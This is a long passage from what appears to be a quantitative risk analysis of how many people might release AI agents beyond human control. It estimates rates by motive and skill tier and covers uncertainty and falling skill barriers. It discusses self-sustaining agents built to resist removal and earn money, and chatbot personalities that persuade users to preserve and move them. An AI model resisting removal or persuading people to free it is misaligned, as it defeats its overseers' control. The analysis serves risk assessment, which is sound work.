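A group can avoid the curse if its members agree to act only when most of them approve. In the 1990s, virus writers discussed a similar agreement called Project Zero, which Gordon describes. Nobody in their community would release a virus to the public for a set period, such as a year. She suspected that one purpose was to make anti-virus companies complacent. But even a sincere agreement works only if every member keeps it, and it does not bind people outside the community.

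### From approval to action

Published surveys are probably little help in estimating how many people have such convictions. No survey appears to have been published on whether people with the relevant skills would release an agent. Surveys about AI rights or AI replacing humans would not measure this, because a person who thinks an AI system can suffer may want laws to protect it, and a person who expects AI to succeed humanity may be content to wait.

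The true share is probably too small for a survey to detect, even if it asks the right question. Suppose that one programmer in 10,000 would release an agent, and that 2% of respondents choose the most extreme answer as a joke or by mistake. In a survey of 1,000 programmers, about 20 would then claim to be willing, but on average only 0.1 would actually be willing, so the survey would overstate willingness by a factor of about 200.

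Even if everyone answered carefully and nobody said yes, a survey of 1,000 people could only rule out rates above about 3,000 per million (0.3%), which is 4,000 times the yearly rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no willing people in the sample.

Sincere answers also overstate how many people would act, because saying yes is easy, while releasing an agent takes time and money and may break the law. Many who approve of a release will lack the skill to do it, and others will be happy to leave it to somebody else.

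Suppose that 5% of able people told a survey that AI agents should be free from human control. The table shows what different ratios of action to approval would imply, starting with Righetti's two for Americans who condone suicide bombing:

| Share of approvers who act each year | Releases per million able people a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 115,000 (as for deadly attacks) | 0.4 |
| 1 in 6,300 (as for joining a jihadist organisation) | 8 |
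| 1 in 1,000 (a guess) | 50 |

The terrorism ratios could be far too low, because releasing an agent is much easier than killing someone or travelling to join an armed group, and a person who thinks the agent is harmless has less reason to hold back. The last row allows for this. The ratios could also be too high, since most people who want AI to be free may never have thought of freeing one themselves.

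But surveys are likely to undercount people who would release an agent out of curiosity or carelessness. Gordon's 16-year-old would have said in a survey that he opposed destructive code, and MJ Rathbun's operator might well have denied any intention of letting an agent attack a stranger. Researchers could get better answers by asking people what they have already done, such as whether they have ever left running an agent they could not stop. They could also give volunteers an agent in a sealed test environment and record how many remove its off switch.

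### Persuasion by the AI itself

A person may also acquire the motive from AI. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then began working on its behalf. Such cases became common in April 2025. Users posted prompts meant to bring out a similar personality in other people's chats, saved records so they could recreate their own, and sometimes moved it to another company's model. Some campaigned for AI rights. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it within days.

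Lopez found the cases by looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. She had recorded 115 cases and had seen many more that she had not yet written down. From these she guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The figure of 115 is an undercount, because she had searched only about half of one list of relevant Reddit communities and some users never post about their experiences. The larger figures are one person's impression, and Lopez says that her data collection was not well organised.

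Readers disagreed about what the cases mean. One objected that users take the initiative and the chatbot only reflects their ideas back at them. Who takes the initiative matters little to a count of releases, so long as the user ends up willing to act. Another reader suggested that users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow beings in danger. If so, many of them also belong in the conviction category, and an estimate should count them only once.

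None of the acts that Lopez describes is a release, because the personalities ran on companies' servers and OpenAI showed that it could withdraw the model. But moving a personality to another provider to preserve it is a step towards release, and the next step would be to run it as an agent on an open-weight model. The people affected included successful developers, some of whom may already know how to do this.

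If chatbots had 500 million regular users at the time, and 2,000 to 20,000 of them became involved in this way within a year, the rate was 4 to 40 per million. If able people are as susceptible as other users, and one in ten of those involved would release an agent, then 0.4 to 4 per million able people would do so each year. People who understand how chatbots work may be less susceptible, although Lopez's cases include AI enthusiasts. The one in ten is a pure guess, and the fraction would rise if a future model's output included requests to be released and instructions for doing it.

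### A range for each motive

| Motive | Releases per million able people a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and pranks | 2–100 | Data on the number of viruses; judgement on how many authors and able programmers there were |
| Carelessness | 10–500 | Judgement |
| Profit and principle | 2–170 | Judgement, starting from a loose count of agents in use |
| Conviction | 0.4–50 | Judgement, with data on terrorism for the ratio at the lower end |
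| Persuasion by an AI | 0.4–4 | Judgement, starting from one researcher's informal count |

Only the first range rests on a record of people releasing programs that they could not take back. Its lower end is about three times the pilot rate used as the middle value for malice. This gives some support to the idea that other motives matter more than malice, but the support is limited because the record includes people who wrote viruses maliciously. Carelessness has the highest range and the weakest evidence, so a good survey of people who run agents could change the overall estimate more than further research on any other motive.

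The ranges apply to short-lived releases. A self-sustaining agent takes months of preparation, which rules out most pranks and nearly all carelessness. Builders who hope to profit from an agent's independence have a reason to do that work, and so do people who believe an AI deserves to survive. These two groups probably matter most among the 1,210 people who might have the skills. Their rates could be higher than the table suggests, because people who want to build such agents are the most likely to learn how.

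## Combining the inputs and stating the uncertainty

The counts of able people and the rates of willingness often come from different populations. Multiplying them assumes that people who can release an AI agent are as willing to do so as the population the rate describes, and that assumption could be wrong by a large factor. Each input is also uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with every multiplication.

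### Whether skill and willingness go together

Let v be the yearly rate of some act in the whole population, and let r be the rate among able people divided by v. If v comes from recorded acts, it already includes follow-through, so the basic calculation becomes:

**λ = N × v × r**

When r is 1, skill and willingness are unrelated. If, for illustration, 100,000 people are able and v is one malicious act per million people a year, then λ is 0.1 releases a year when r is 1. It falls to 0.01 if able people are a tenth as willing as everyone else, and rises to 1 if they are ten times as willing.

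An estimate that leaves out r effectively sets it to 1. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) does this for biological weapons. It estimates the probability that an AI model's instructions would work if somebody followed them step by step, then multiplies that by the number of mass murders in 2017, which it puts at 30 using FBI data. This assumes that people who commit mass murder are as likely to succeed as anyone else who follows the instructions.

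The main reason to expect an r below 1 is that skilled people have more to lose. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and such people rarely want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves. He names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions.

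Able people may be less willing than others to attack, even though many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei argues that if an attack is hard enough, those who succeed will be highly able despite this lower willingness. For example, suppose a country has one million skilled people and 99 million others. Each year, one in a million of the skilled and ten in a million of the others attempt an attack, so r is about 0.1. If skilled attackers succeed half the time and the others succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the skilled carry out 0.5 successful attacks a year and the others about 0.1. About five-sixths of the successful attackers are skilled, although skilled people are only a tenth as willing as the others.

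That reply works less well for evidence about who joins violent groups, because joining is easier than carrying out a difficult attack. *Engineers of jihad*, by Gambetta and Hertog, found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had a background in engineering. Their earlier research covered 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, of whom at least 78, or 19%, had studied engineering. Engineers made up about 2% of working men in the same countries, or 3.5% if Singapore is included, which implies an r of between five and nine. Part of this reflects education in general, since public records are less likely to include ordinary members, who may have had less schooling than leaders. But among those with a known university subject, 44% had chosen engineering, compared with 18% of male students in their countries. Gambetta and Hertog found no sign that the groups picked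 recruits for their technical skills.

But engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where social science and humanities students are prominent, so r for the same profession can be well above 1 for one cause and close to zero for another. A civil engineer's training also has little to do with running an AI agent. The finding is good evidence that technical education does not reliably protect against violent motives, but it does not give a value of r for programmers.

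People who learn a skill in order to use it can raise r much further. If one person in a million is willing each year, that makes 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If skill were unrelated to willingness, the expected number of them among the 100,000 able people would be 0.1. If just one of the 8,000 learned the skill in order to use it, λ would rise from 0.1 to 1.1, and r from 1 to 11. Most violent people may lack the patience to do this, but the example requires only one in 8,000 to have it. By contrast, if having a career to lose deterred every existing expert, λ would fall by only 0.1. This asymmetry is a good reason to take values of r above 1 seriously, even if one finds Amodei's description of the typical expert convincing.

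r also depends on the motive. Fear of losing a career deters people who know they are doing something terrible more than people who think a release is harmless. For curiosity, r is probably above 1, because the people most interested in autonomous agents are the ones who learn to run them. For recklessness, r could be above or below 1, since experience makes some people cautious and others overconfident. If one person in 10,000 is reckless enough to release an agent in a given year and r is 1, the 100,000 able people would carry out ten releases a year. Recklessness would then cause more releases than malice even if able people were ten times as malicious as the public. The two would cause equal numbers only if able people were also a tenth as reckless as the public.

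### Adding up tiers and motives

The rates for malice and the other motives already include r because they apply to able people, so multiplying by r again would count it twice. The next table combines these rates with the illustrative counts of 968,000 people who could manage at least a short release and 1,210 who could build a self-sustaining agent. The middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high ends, so it differs from each by the same factor. For malice, the middle value is the pilot rate.

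| Motive | Range per million able people a year | Middle | Short-lived releases a year | Self-sustaining agents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.01–10 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Curiosity and pranks | 2–100 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Carelessness | 10–500 | 71 | 68 | – |
| Profit and principle | 2–170 | 18 | 18 | 0.022 |
| Conviction | 0.4–50 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Persuasion by an AI | 0.4–4 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.002 |
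| Total | 15–834 | 110 | 106 | 0.03 |

Most of the 106 a year are small experiments that end when the credit runs out. Carelessness accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, and malice for less than 1%.

The tiers do not overlap. Tier 1 adds nothing because its members depend on a hosted model. The fourth column includes the 1,210 people in tier 3 because they could also make short-lived releases, but this makes no practical difference to the total of 968,000.

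The motives overlap, since a person whom a chatbot persuades may also act from conviction. An estimator can count such a person only once, under the motive without which they would not have acted. Even if that motive cannot be identified, the true total must lie between 68, the table's figure for the most common motive, and 106, the sum across all motives. Overlap could therefore reduce the total by at most 36%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the rates.

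The last column already leaves out curiosity and carelessness, which rarely lead to months of work, but it needs two more adjustments. First, some people give up. By Righetti's figures, 16% of those willing to put in a month would still be working after six, which reduces the estimate from 0.03 to about 0.005 releases a year. Second, the rates come from people who could manage a short release, and those who have learned to build a self-sustaining agent may be much more willing to release one. If they are ten times as willing, the estimate rises to about 0.05 a year, or one release every 20 years. All of this assumes that a suitable model is available.

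The two results should stay separate. Their sum is still 106, which hides the self-sustaining agents, even though one such agent could matter more than a year of hobbyists' experiments.

### How the uncertainties combine

The earlier example assumed 100,000 able people and one malicious act per million, but N, v and r could each easily be ten times too high or too low. Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be at least ten times the best guess as at most a tenth of it. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of ten of its best guess.

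If all three were ten times too low, the true product would be 1,000 times the estimate. But independent errors rarely all point the same way. To combine them, one writes each factor as a power of ten, squares the powers, adds them and takes the square root:

**10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54**

With a median of 0.1 releases a year, the 90% interval for λ therefore runs from about 0.002 to 5.4 releases a year, or from about one every 500 years to one every ten weeks.

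The mean is much higher than the median because a few very large possible values pull it up. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Each input has an s of ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40, since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. For the product of all three inputs, s is 1.40 × √3 = 2.42.

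**mean ÷ median = e^(s²/2) = e^2.94 ≈ 19**

The mean is therefore 1.9 releases a year, but there is an 89% chance that the true rate is lower. If a report gave only "an expected 1.9 releases a year", most readers would take that for the most likely outcome.

Using the median or the mean in the formula for the chance of at least one release gives two very different answers, and both are wrong:

| Value of λ used in 1 − e^(−λ) | Chance of at least one release in a year |
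|---|---|
| The median, 0.1 | 10% |
| The mean, 1.9 | 85% |
| Every possible value, averaging the resulting chances | 26% |

The 85% is misleading because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A true rate of 50 releases a year would raise the mean ten times as much as a rate of five, but either rate would make a release within the year practically certain. The 10% is too low because it does not account for the possibility that the rate is far above the median.

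A computer can estimate the 26% by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws N, v and r at random from their distributions, multiplies them to get λ, and calculates the chance of at least one release. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. The average chance settles quickly, but the mean of λ settles slowly because the largest 1% of draws account for more than half of it. With 1,000 draws, the standard error would be about 60% of the mean, so two people running the same model could report quite different means.

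Uncertainty about the rate also affects estimates over longer periods. The chance of at least one release in ten years is about 58%, not the 95% that an independent 26% chance each year would give, because the unknown rate stays the same from year to year. If the first year passes without a release, the rate is more likely to be one of the low ones, so the estimated chance for the second year falls below 26%.

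These figures assume that errors in the inputs are unrelated. But a program that made releases easy would probably raise both the number of able people and the temptation to try. If errors in N and r had a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty would grow from 54-fold to 100-fold. The errors could also offset each other. Raising the estimate of able people from 100,000 to a million mostly adds casual users, who may be less willing than dedicated ones. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the uncertainty to 26-fold.

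Learning the exact value of one input would also leave a 26-fold uncertainty in either direction from the other two. Even with an exact count of able people, the top of the interval would be nearly 700 times the bottom.

### Ranges for the worked estimate

For short-lived releases, suppose that N is uncertain tenfold either way around 968,000. The central estimate of the summed rate is 110 per million, with a range of 15 to 834, or about 7.5-fold either way. This range comes from adding the low ends together and the high ends together, which assumes that the guesses are all too high or all too low at once. That is plausible when one person made most of them. Combining the 10-fold and 7.5-fold uncertainties by the same method gives 21-fold, so the 90% interval is about 5 to 2,300 releases a year.

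If the errors for different motives were independent, the interval would be roughly 10 to 2,400. The median would rise to about 150, because a few motives would probably be well above their middle values and would add more to the total than the others subtracted. Whether or not the errors are independent, these inputs make at least one short-lived release in a year almost certain, even at the bottom of the interval.

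The estimate for self-sustaining agents has three uncertain inputs: the number of able people, their willingness to start, and the combined effect of giving up and self-selection. If each could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate has a median of 0.05 releases a year and a 90% interval of about 0.001 to 2.7. Averaged over that uncertainty, the chance of at least one release in a year is 19%.

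This again depends on whether a suitable model exists. If the chance of that is one in five, an illustrative figure, the overall chance of a release is 19% × 0.2, or about 4%. Multiplying N by one in five at the start and running the same calculation would give about 7%. That is too high because it treats the number of able people as 242, when it is 1,210 if a suitable model exists and zero if not.

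### What happened when experts supplied the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, combined uncertain inputs in much the same way. It modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, it multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It compared a world without useful AI, a world with the best models of late 2025, and a world with models that could complete every task in two tests of hacking skill.

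For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they used human experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each of about 50 questions, the experts separately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and answered a second time. This method, known as a Delphi study, is meant to share information without forcing agreement.

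The simulation picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process. It kept each expert's numbers together because an expert's errors may be correlated. Someone who overrates AI may expect both too many attackers and too much damage, and combining that person's estimate of attackers with a sceptic's estimate of damage would make the errors appear to cancel out.

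The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, they disagreed more about quantities but about as much as before on probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1. The number of people able to release an agent has no such limit. The yearly rate of willingness is formally a probability, but it is so small that the limit doesn't narrow the estimates, and two guesses far below 1, such as one in a thousand and one in a million, can still differ by a factor of 1,000.

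For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of an AI model told to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware questions that humans had also answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the product would be 97% lower. At some levels of AI capability, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts' answers also varied less, which could mean that they were more accurate, or equally that they were similar because they all came from one model.

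Human experts were not always careful either. One gave a value that was one-third of the starting figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, so some of the stated ranges are probably too narrow, and even a well-run survey may understate how uncertain its result is.

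All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. This is expected when several factors are all poorly known, as in the three-input example.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method in more detail and describe a test of it. They asked a specialist to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test had one reviewer and covered only probabilities, while the larger disagreements were about quantities. They also admit that their model does not connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, although more people would probably attack when success is more likely. This omission is similar to leaving out r. The experts gave ranges for the average and not for rare extreme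 events, so the method probably understates the total harm where a few disasters cause most of it.

Sources disagree about how far data can correct such estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attackers by the chance of success and the harm, and reports that observed frequencies support all three terms for cyberattacks. But in biology, the recent rate of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, so researchers have to ask how well a hypothetical attacker would do. Murray and colleagues are less confident about cybercrime. They found little data on the number of attackers or how often each one tries, because criminals do not publish this information and victims often do not disclose attacks.

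They also describe a difficulty that applies to AI agents. For an attack that already happens, experts can estimate how much AI multiplies the number of attackers. For an attack that does not yet happen, the starting number is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The experts would have to choose an absolute number instead, with much less to guide them. For self-sustaining agents, both N and w would have to be chosen this way.

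Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risk to deal with first. The worked estimate for AI agents has the same strengths and weaknesses and is based on even less data. Its total of 106 short-lived releases a year could be wrong by a factor of 20, but an error in the number of able people would change the estimate for every motive by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. The rate for malice would match the rate for carelessness only if malice were at the top of its range and carelessness at the bottom of its range, both 10 per million.

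## How the estimate changes when less skill is needed

The number of able people, N, affects the estimate for every motive, and progress in AI is likely to change N faster than any other input. When a model or a ready-made program does part of the work, some people who previously lacked the skill to release an autonomous agent become able to do so.

### Lowering the bar

Suppose that skill follows a bell curve and that a release requires skill well above average. The table shows how many people per million have enough skill as the required level falls. It also shows the result for a logistic curve with the same average and standard deviation, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has more people at the extremes.

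| Bar (standard deviations above the mean) | Able per million, bell curve | Growth from row above | Able per million, logistic curve | Growth from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 706 | – |
| 3 | 1,350 | 43-fold | 4,314 | 6-fold |
| 2 | 22,750 | 17-fold | 25,900 | 6-fold |
| 1 | 158,700 | 7-fold | 140,200 | 5-fold |

The height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Each further standard deviation from the mean therefore reduces the height by a larger factor, so the higher the skill threshold, the more people there are just below it for each person above it.

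In the illustrative chain, 968,000 of 48.4 million developers could manage at least a short release, and 1,210 could build a self-sustaining agent. If skill follows a bell curve, these tasks require skill about 2.05 and 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. If building a self-sustaining agent required one standard deviation less skill, the number of developers who could do it would rise from 1,210 to about 54,000. If it required two standard deviations less, the number would rise to nearly a million.

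Nobody has shown that this kind of skill follows a bell curve. The two curves in the table differ by only 14% at two standard deviations but 22-fold at four, so data on ordinary programmers would barely help to choose between them. Skill could also be clustered. If a few thousand specialists were far above the required level and everyone else far below it, the requirement could fall a long way before anyone else met it, and then millions of people could meet it at once.

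Uncertainty about how much skill is needed also raises the average estimate. If the required skill is equally likely to be three, four or five standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve, the average number of able people is 461 per million, nearly 15 times the number at four standard deviations.

### How willing the newcomers are

Expected releases grow in proportion to N only if the newly able people are as willing as those who were able before. If N grows k-fold and the newcomers are q times as willing as the original group, then:

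**growth in λ = 1 + q(k − 1)**

The worked estimate of λ for self-sustaining agents was 0.05 releases a year if a suitable model exists. If N grows 43-fold and the newcomers are as willing as the original group, λ rises to about 2.2 a year. If the newcomers are ten times as willing, λ grows 421-fold, to about 21 a year. If they are a tenth as willing, it grows about fivefold, to 0.26 a year.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect a high q. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is limited, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If the same is true of AI agents, some newcomers will have wanted to release one before they were able to. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument about biotechnology, quoted in *Exaggerating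 the risks*, a series critical of such estimates. He expects the pool of people with access to grow "thousands or millions of times larger", making it more likely to include somebody with a very rare wish to kill everyone. For AI agents, a thousandfold increase is conceivable, but a millionfold increase from 1,210 would mean that 1.2 billion people could build a self-sustaining agent.

The worked estimate suggests a low q. It assumes that people who have learned to build self-sustaining agents are ten times as willing as other able people, because many of them learned the skill in order to use it. Newcomers who became able because the software improved did not seek out the skill, so q would be 0.1.

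But an easier release usually also takes less time, so fewer people give up. If the work took one month instead of six, everyone willing to put in a month would finish, compared with 16% before. The original group would then make about 0.31 releases a year and the newcomers about 1.3. The total of 1.6 is 32 times the original estimate, even though the newcomers are much less willing.

Righetti considers a similar change in biology. In his scenario, AI enables another ten percentage points of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps people plan and carry out attacks. The yearly chance that an individual or small team causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%. If the only change were a ten-point rise in the laboratory success rate of the bachelor's graduates in his earlier figures, the number of able people would grow sixfold but attempts would only triple,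 because he thinks these graduates are less willing than people with doctorates.

### Where growth levels off

Lowering the skill requirement adds few releasers once nearly everyone interested is already able. Suppose 10,000 people would like to release an agent, and their skill averages two standard deviations above other developers', with the same spread, because their interest led them to learn.

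| Bar (standard deviations above developers' mean) | Growth in all able developers | Interested people who are able | Growth in interested people who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 228 | – |
| 3 | 43-fold | 1,587 | 7-fold |
| 2 | 17-fold | 5,000 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 7-fold | 8,413 | 1.7-fold |
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 9,772 | 1.2-fold |

As the required skill falls from four standard deviations above the mean to one, the number of able developers grows 5,000-fold, but the number who are both able and interested grows only 37-fold, because the correlation factor r falls from about 700 to 5. An estimate that holds r constant while N grows will therefore predict far too many releases. Once the required skill falls below one standard deviation, the number of releases depends mainly on how many people become interested, how many give up and how much computing costs.

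The number of people producing modified open-weight models rose by only about 65% after a program reduced the work to a single command, which is some evidence of this levelling off. Millions of people could presumably have typed the command, but few wanted to publish a modified model, and others may not have heard of the program.

### Removing a step

A falling bar can also change who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson treat a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an actor's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as the actor becomes more powerful, meaning better resourced and more capable. They also assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more numerous than strong ones. One way to write these assumptions is:

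**p(x) = ½ × [1 + tanh(g × (x − x₀))]**

**number of actors with power x ∝ x^(−α)**

Here p(x) is the chance that an actor with power x completes one step. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so p(x) rises from 0 to 1. An actor with power x₀ succeeds half the time, and a larger g makes the curve steeper. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α makes strong actors rarer. If there are n equally difficult steps and everyone tries once, the number of successes by actors with power x is proportional to:

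**x^(−α) × p(x)^n**

Multiplying by p(x) at every step penalises weak actors more than strong ones. The table shows this for three groups, with illustrative values of g = 0.5, x₀ = 5 and α = 3.

| Steps | Share of successes by 1,000,000 weak actors (x = 1) | By 8,000 middling actors (x = 5) | By 1,000 strong actors (x = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost none | 21% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 50% | 49% |
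| 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 17% | 4% |

A weak actor completes a single step 1.8% of the time but completes five steps in a row only about twice in a billion attempts. If a million weak actors each tried a five-step attack, almost certainly none would succeed, but they would account for most successful one-step attacks.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an attack did occur, the attacker would probably be powerful, but that weak actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls. Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, says they conclude that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger, but that is true in their model only when an attack takes few steps. Nelson still seems to think powerful actors deserve attention. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman,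 a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

In the chain for AI agents, one in 20 people who could manage a short release could also protect the agent against removal, and one in ten of those could also set it up to earn and spend money. If software handled the protection, tier 3 would grow from 1,210 to 24,200 people. If software also handled the setup for earning and spending, tier 3 would grow to 242,000, and most of its members would be ordinary developers. A single skilled person could cause this growth by publishing such software.

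AI might instead make every step slightly easier without removing any. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses results from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks about making a biological threat. Half had a chatbot as well as the internet. Walsh treats the accuracy scores as probabilities of success and multiplies them across the five steps. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded, this gives 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. Expected deaths rise 3.4-fold, although the average chance of success at each step rises only from about 35% to 44%.

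Walsh presents these figures as an exercise. A good score on a written answer does not mean that the person who wrote it could do the work, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But the calculation shows why a trial designed to detect a large effect at one step could miss a substantial effect on the whole chain.

### One very hard step

Montague argues that one step in a biological attack is so hard that making the others easier hardly matters. That step is finding out whether a newly designed virus will spread from person to person in the real world. According to Montague, this depends almost entirely on the people it infects and their surroundings, so no AI, however good, could predict it from the virus alone. The designer would have to test the virus, and tests on laboratory animals are a poor guide to how a disease spreads among people. Montague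 estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could do it.

The argument fits the risk chain model, since Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest step is the main limit when steps differ in difficulty. In the example above, weak actors carry out 78% of successful one-step attacks. Adding a second step with x₀ = 10, which strong actors complete half the time, cuts weak actors' share to 0.4% and raises strong actors' share to 94%.

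Montague's estimate of how hard the testing is rests on judgement, and his argument applies mainly to new viruses. He names smallpox as an exception because somebody could make it without testing whether it spreads, though he expects existing vaccines and knowledge to help contain it. He thinks an untested new virus would probably fail to spread. But if a very large number of people released untested viruses, even a tiny chance of each one spreading could matter.

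Building a self-sustaining agent may also involve one step that is much harder than the rest, such as making it survive attempts to remove it. As with a virus, testing this fully would require a release. But a failed test might cost only a few hundred dollars, and the releaser could change the code and try again the same day. Montague expects each spreading organism to need its own solution, whereas many people could copy a working program. One hard step would therefore keep N low only until somebody solved it and shared the solution. Defenders might then find a way to block the shared program, and people with little skill would be slow to adapt it.

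### Whether AI helps beginners

The best public experiment comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author) reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

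Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

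Other results from the trial are more favourable to AI. People with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them than of people without AI reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

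For the three central tasks together, the same model gives a 1.3-fold improvement, which raises the success rate from 6.6% without AI to 8.7%. On a bell curve, this is the same as lowering the bar by 0.15 standard deviations. If the bar were four standard deviations above the mean, lowering it by that much would multiply the number of able people by 1.8. The top of the estimate's interval, 2.35-fold, corresponds to lowering the bar by about half a standard deviation, which would multiply the number by seven. A modest benefit to beginners could therefore go with a larger proportional increase in the number of people with very rare skills, provided that AI helps skilled people by the same amount, which the trial did not test.

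The participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the trial leaves out obstacles that an attacker would face. The trial may also understate what AI can do, because participants received only four hours of training in using it and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's ability to use them will improve.

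The result is a poor guide to software because a chatbot can only tell a person how to handle cells, whereas an AI agent can do much of the computer work itself. A software trial would have to compare how many beginners can set up a lasting agent with and without AI, and nobody appears to have published one. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 study of software development by Becker and colleagues among experiments whose results often differed from what tests of the models suggested, which is a reason not to treat a high test score as proof that beginners will succeed.

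For now, the most relevant evidence comes from tests of what models can do by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11, and a full run cost an estimated $46.

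The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. The result supports the idea that software can replace a person's years of training at individual steps, but someone might still have to step in when the agent gets stuck.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research organisation's work on the subject, describes a more realistic case from October 2026. A newer model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Writing such attacks normally takes specialist skill, but this is only one of the skills a self-sustaining agent might need, and the experimenters knew how to set up the task.

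### When a capability becomes available to everyone

A new capability usually appears first in a hosted model, whose developer can cut off anyone who uses it to release an agent. When N will rise therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match that capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

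The delay appears to be longer for hacking. AISI estimates it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These estimates are based on different models and tests, so it is unclear whether the delay is still shrinking.

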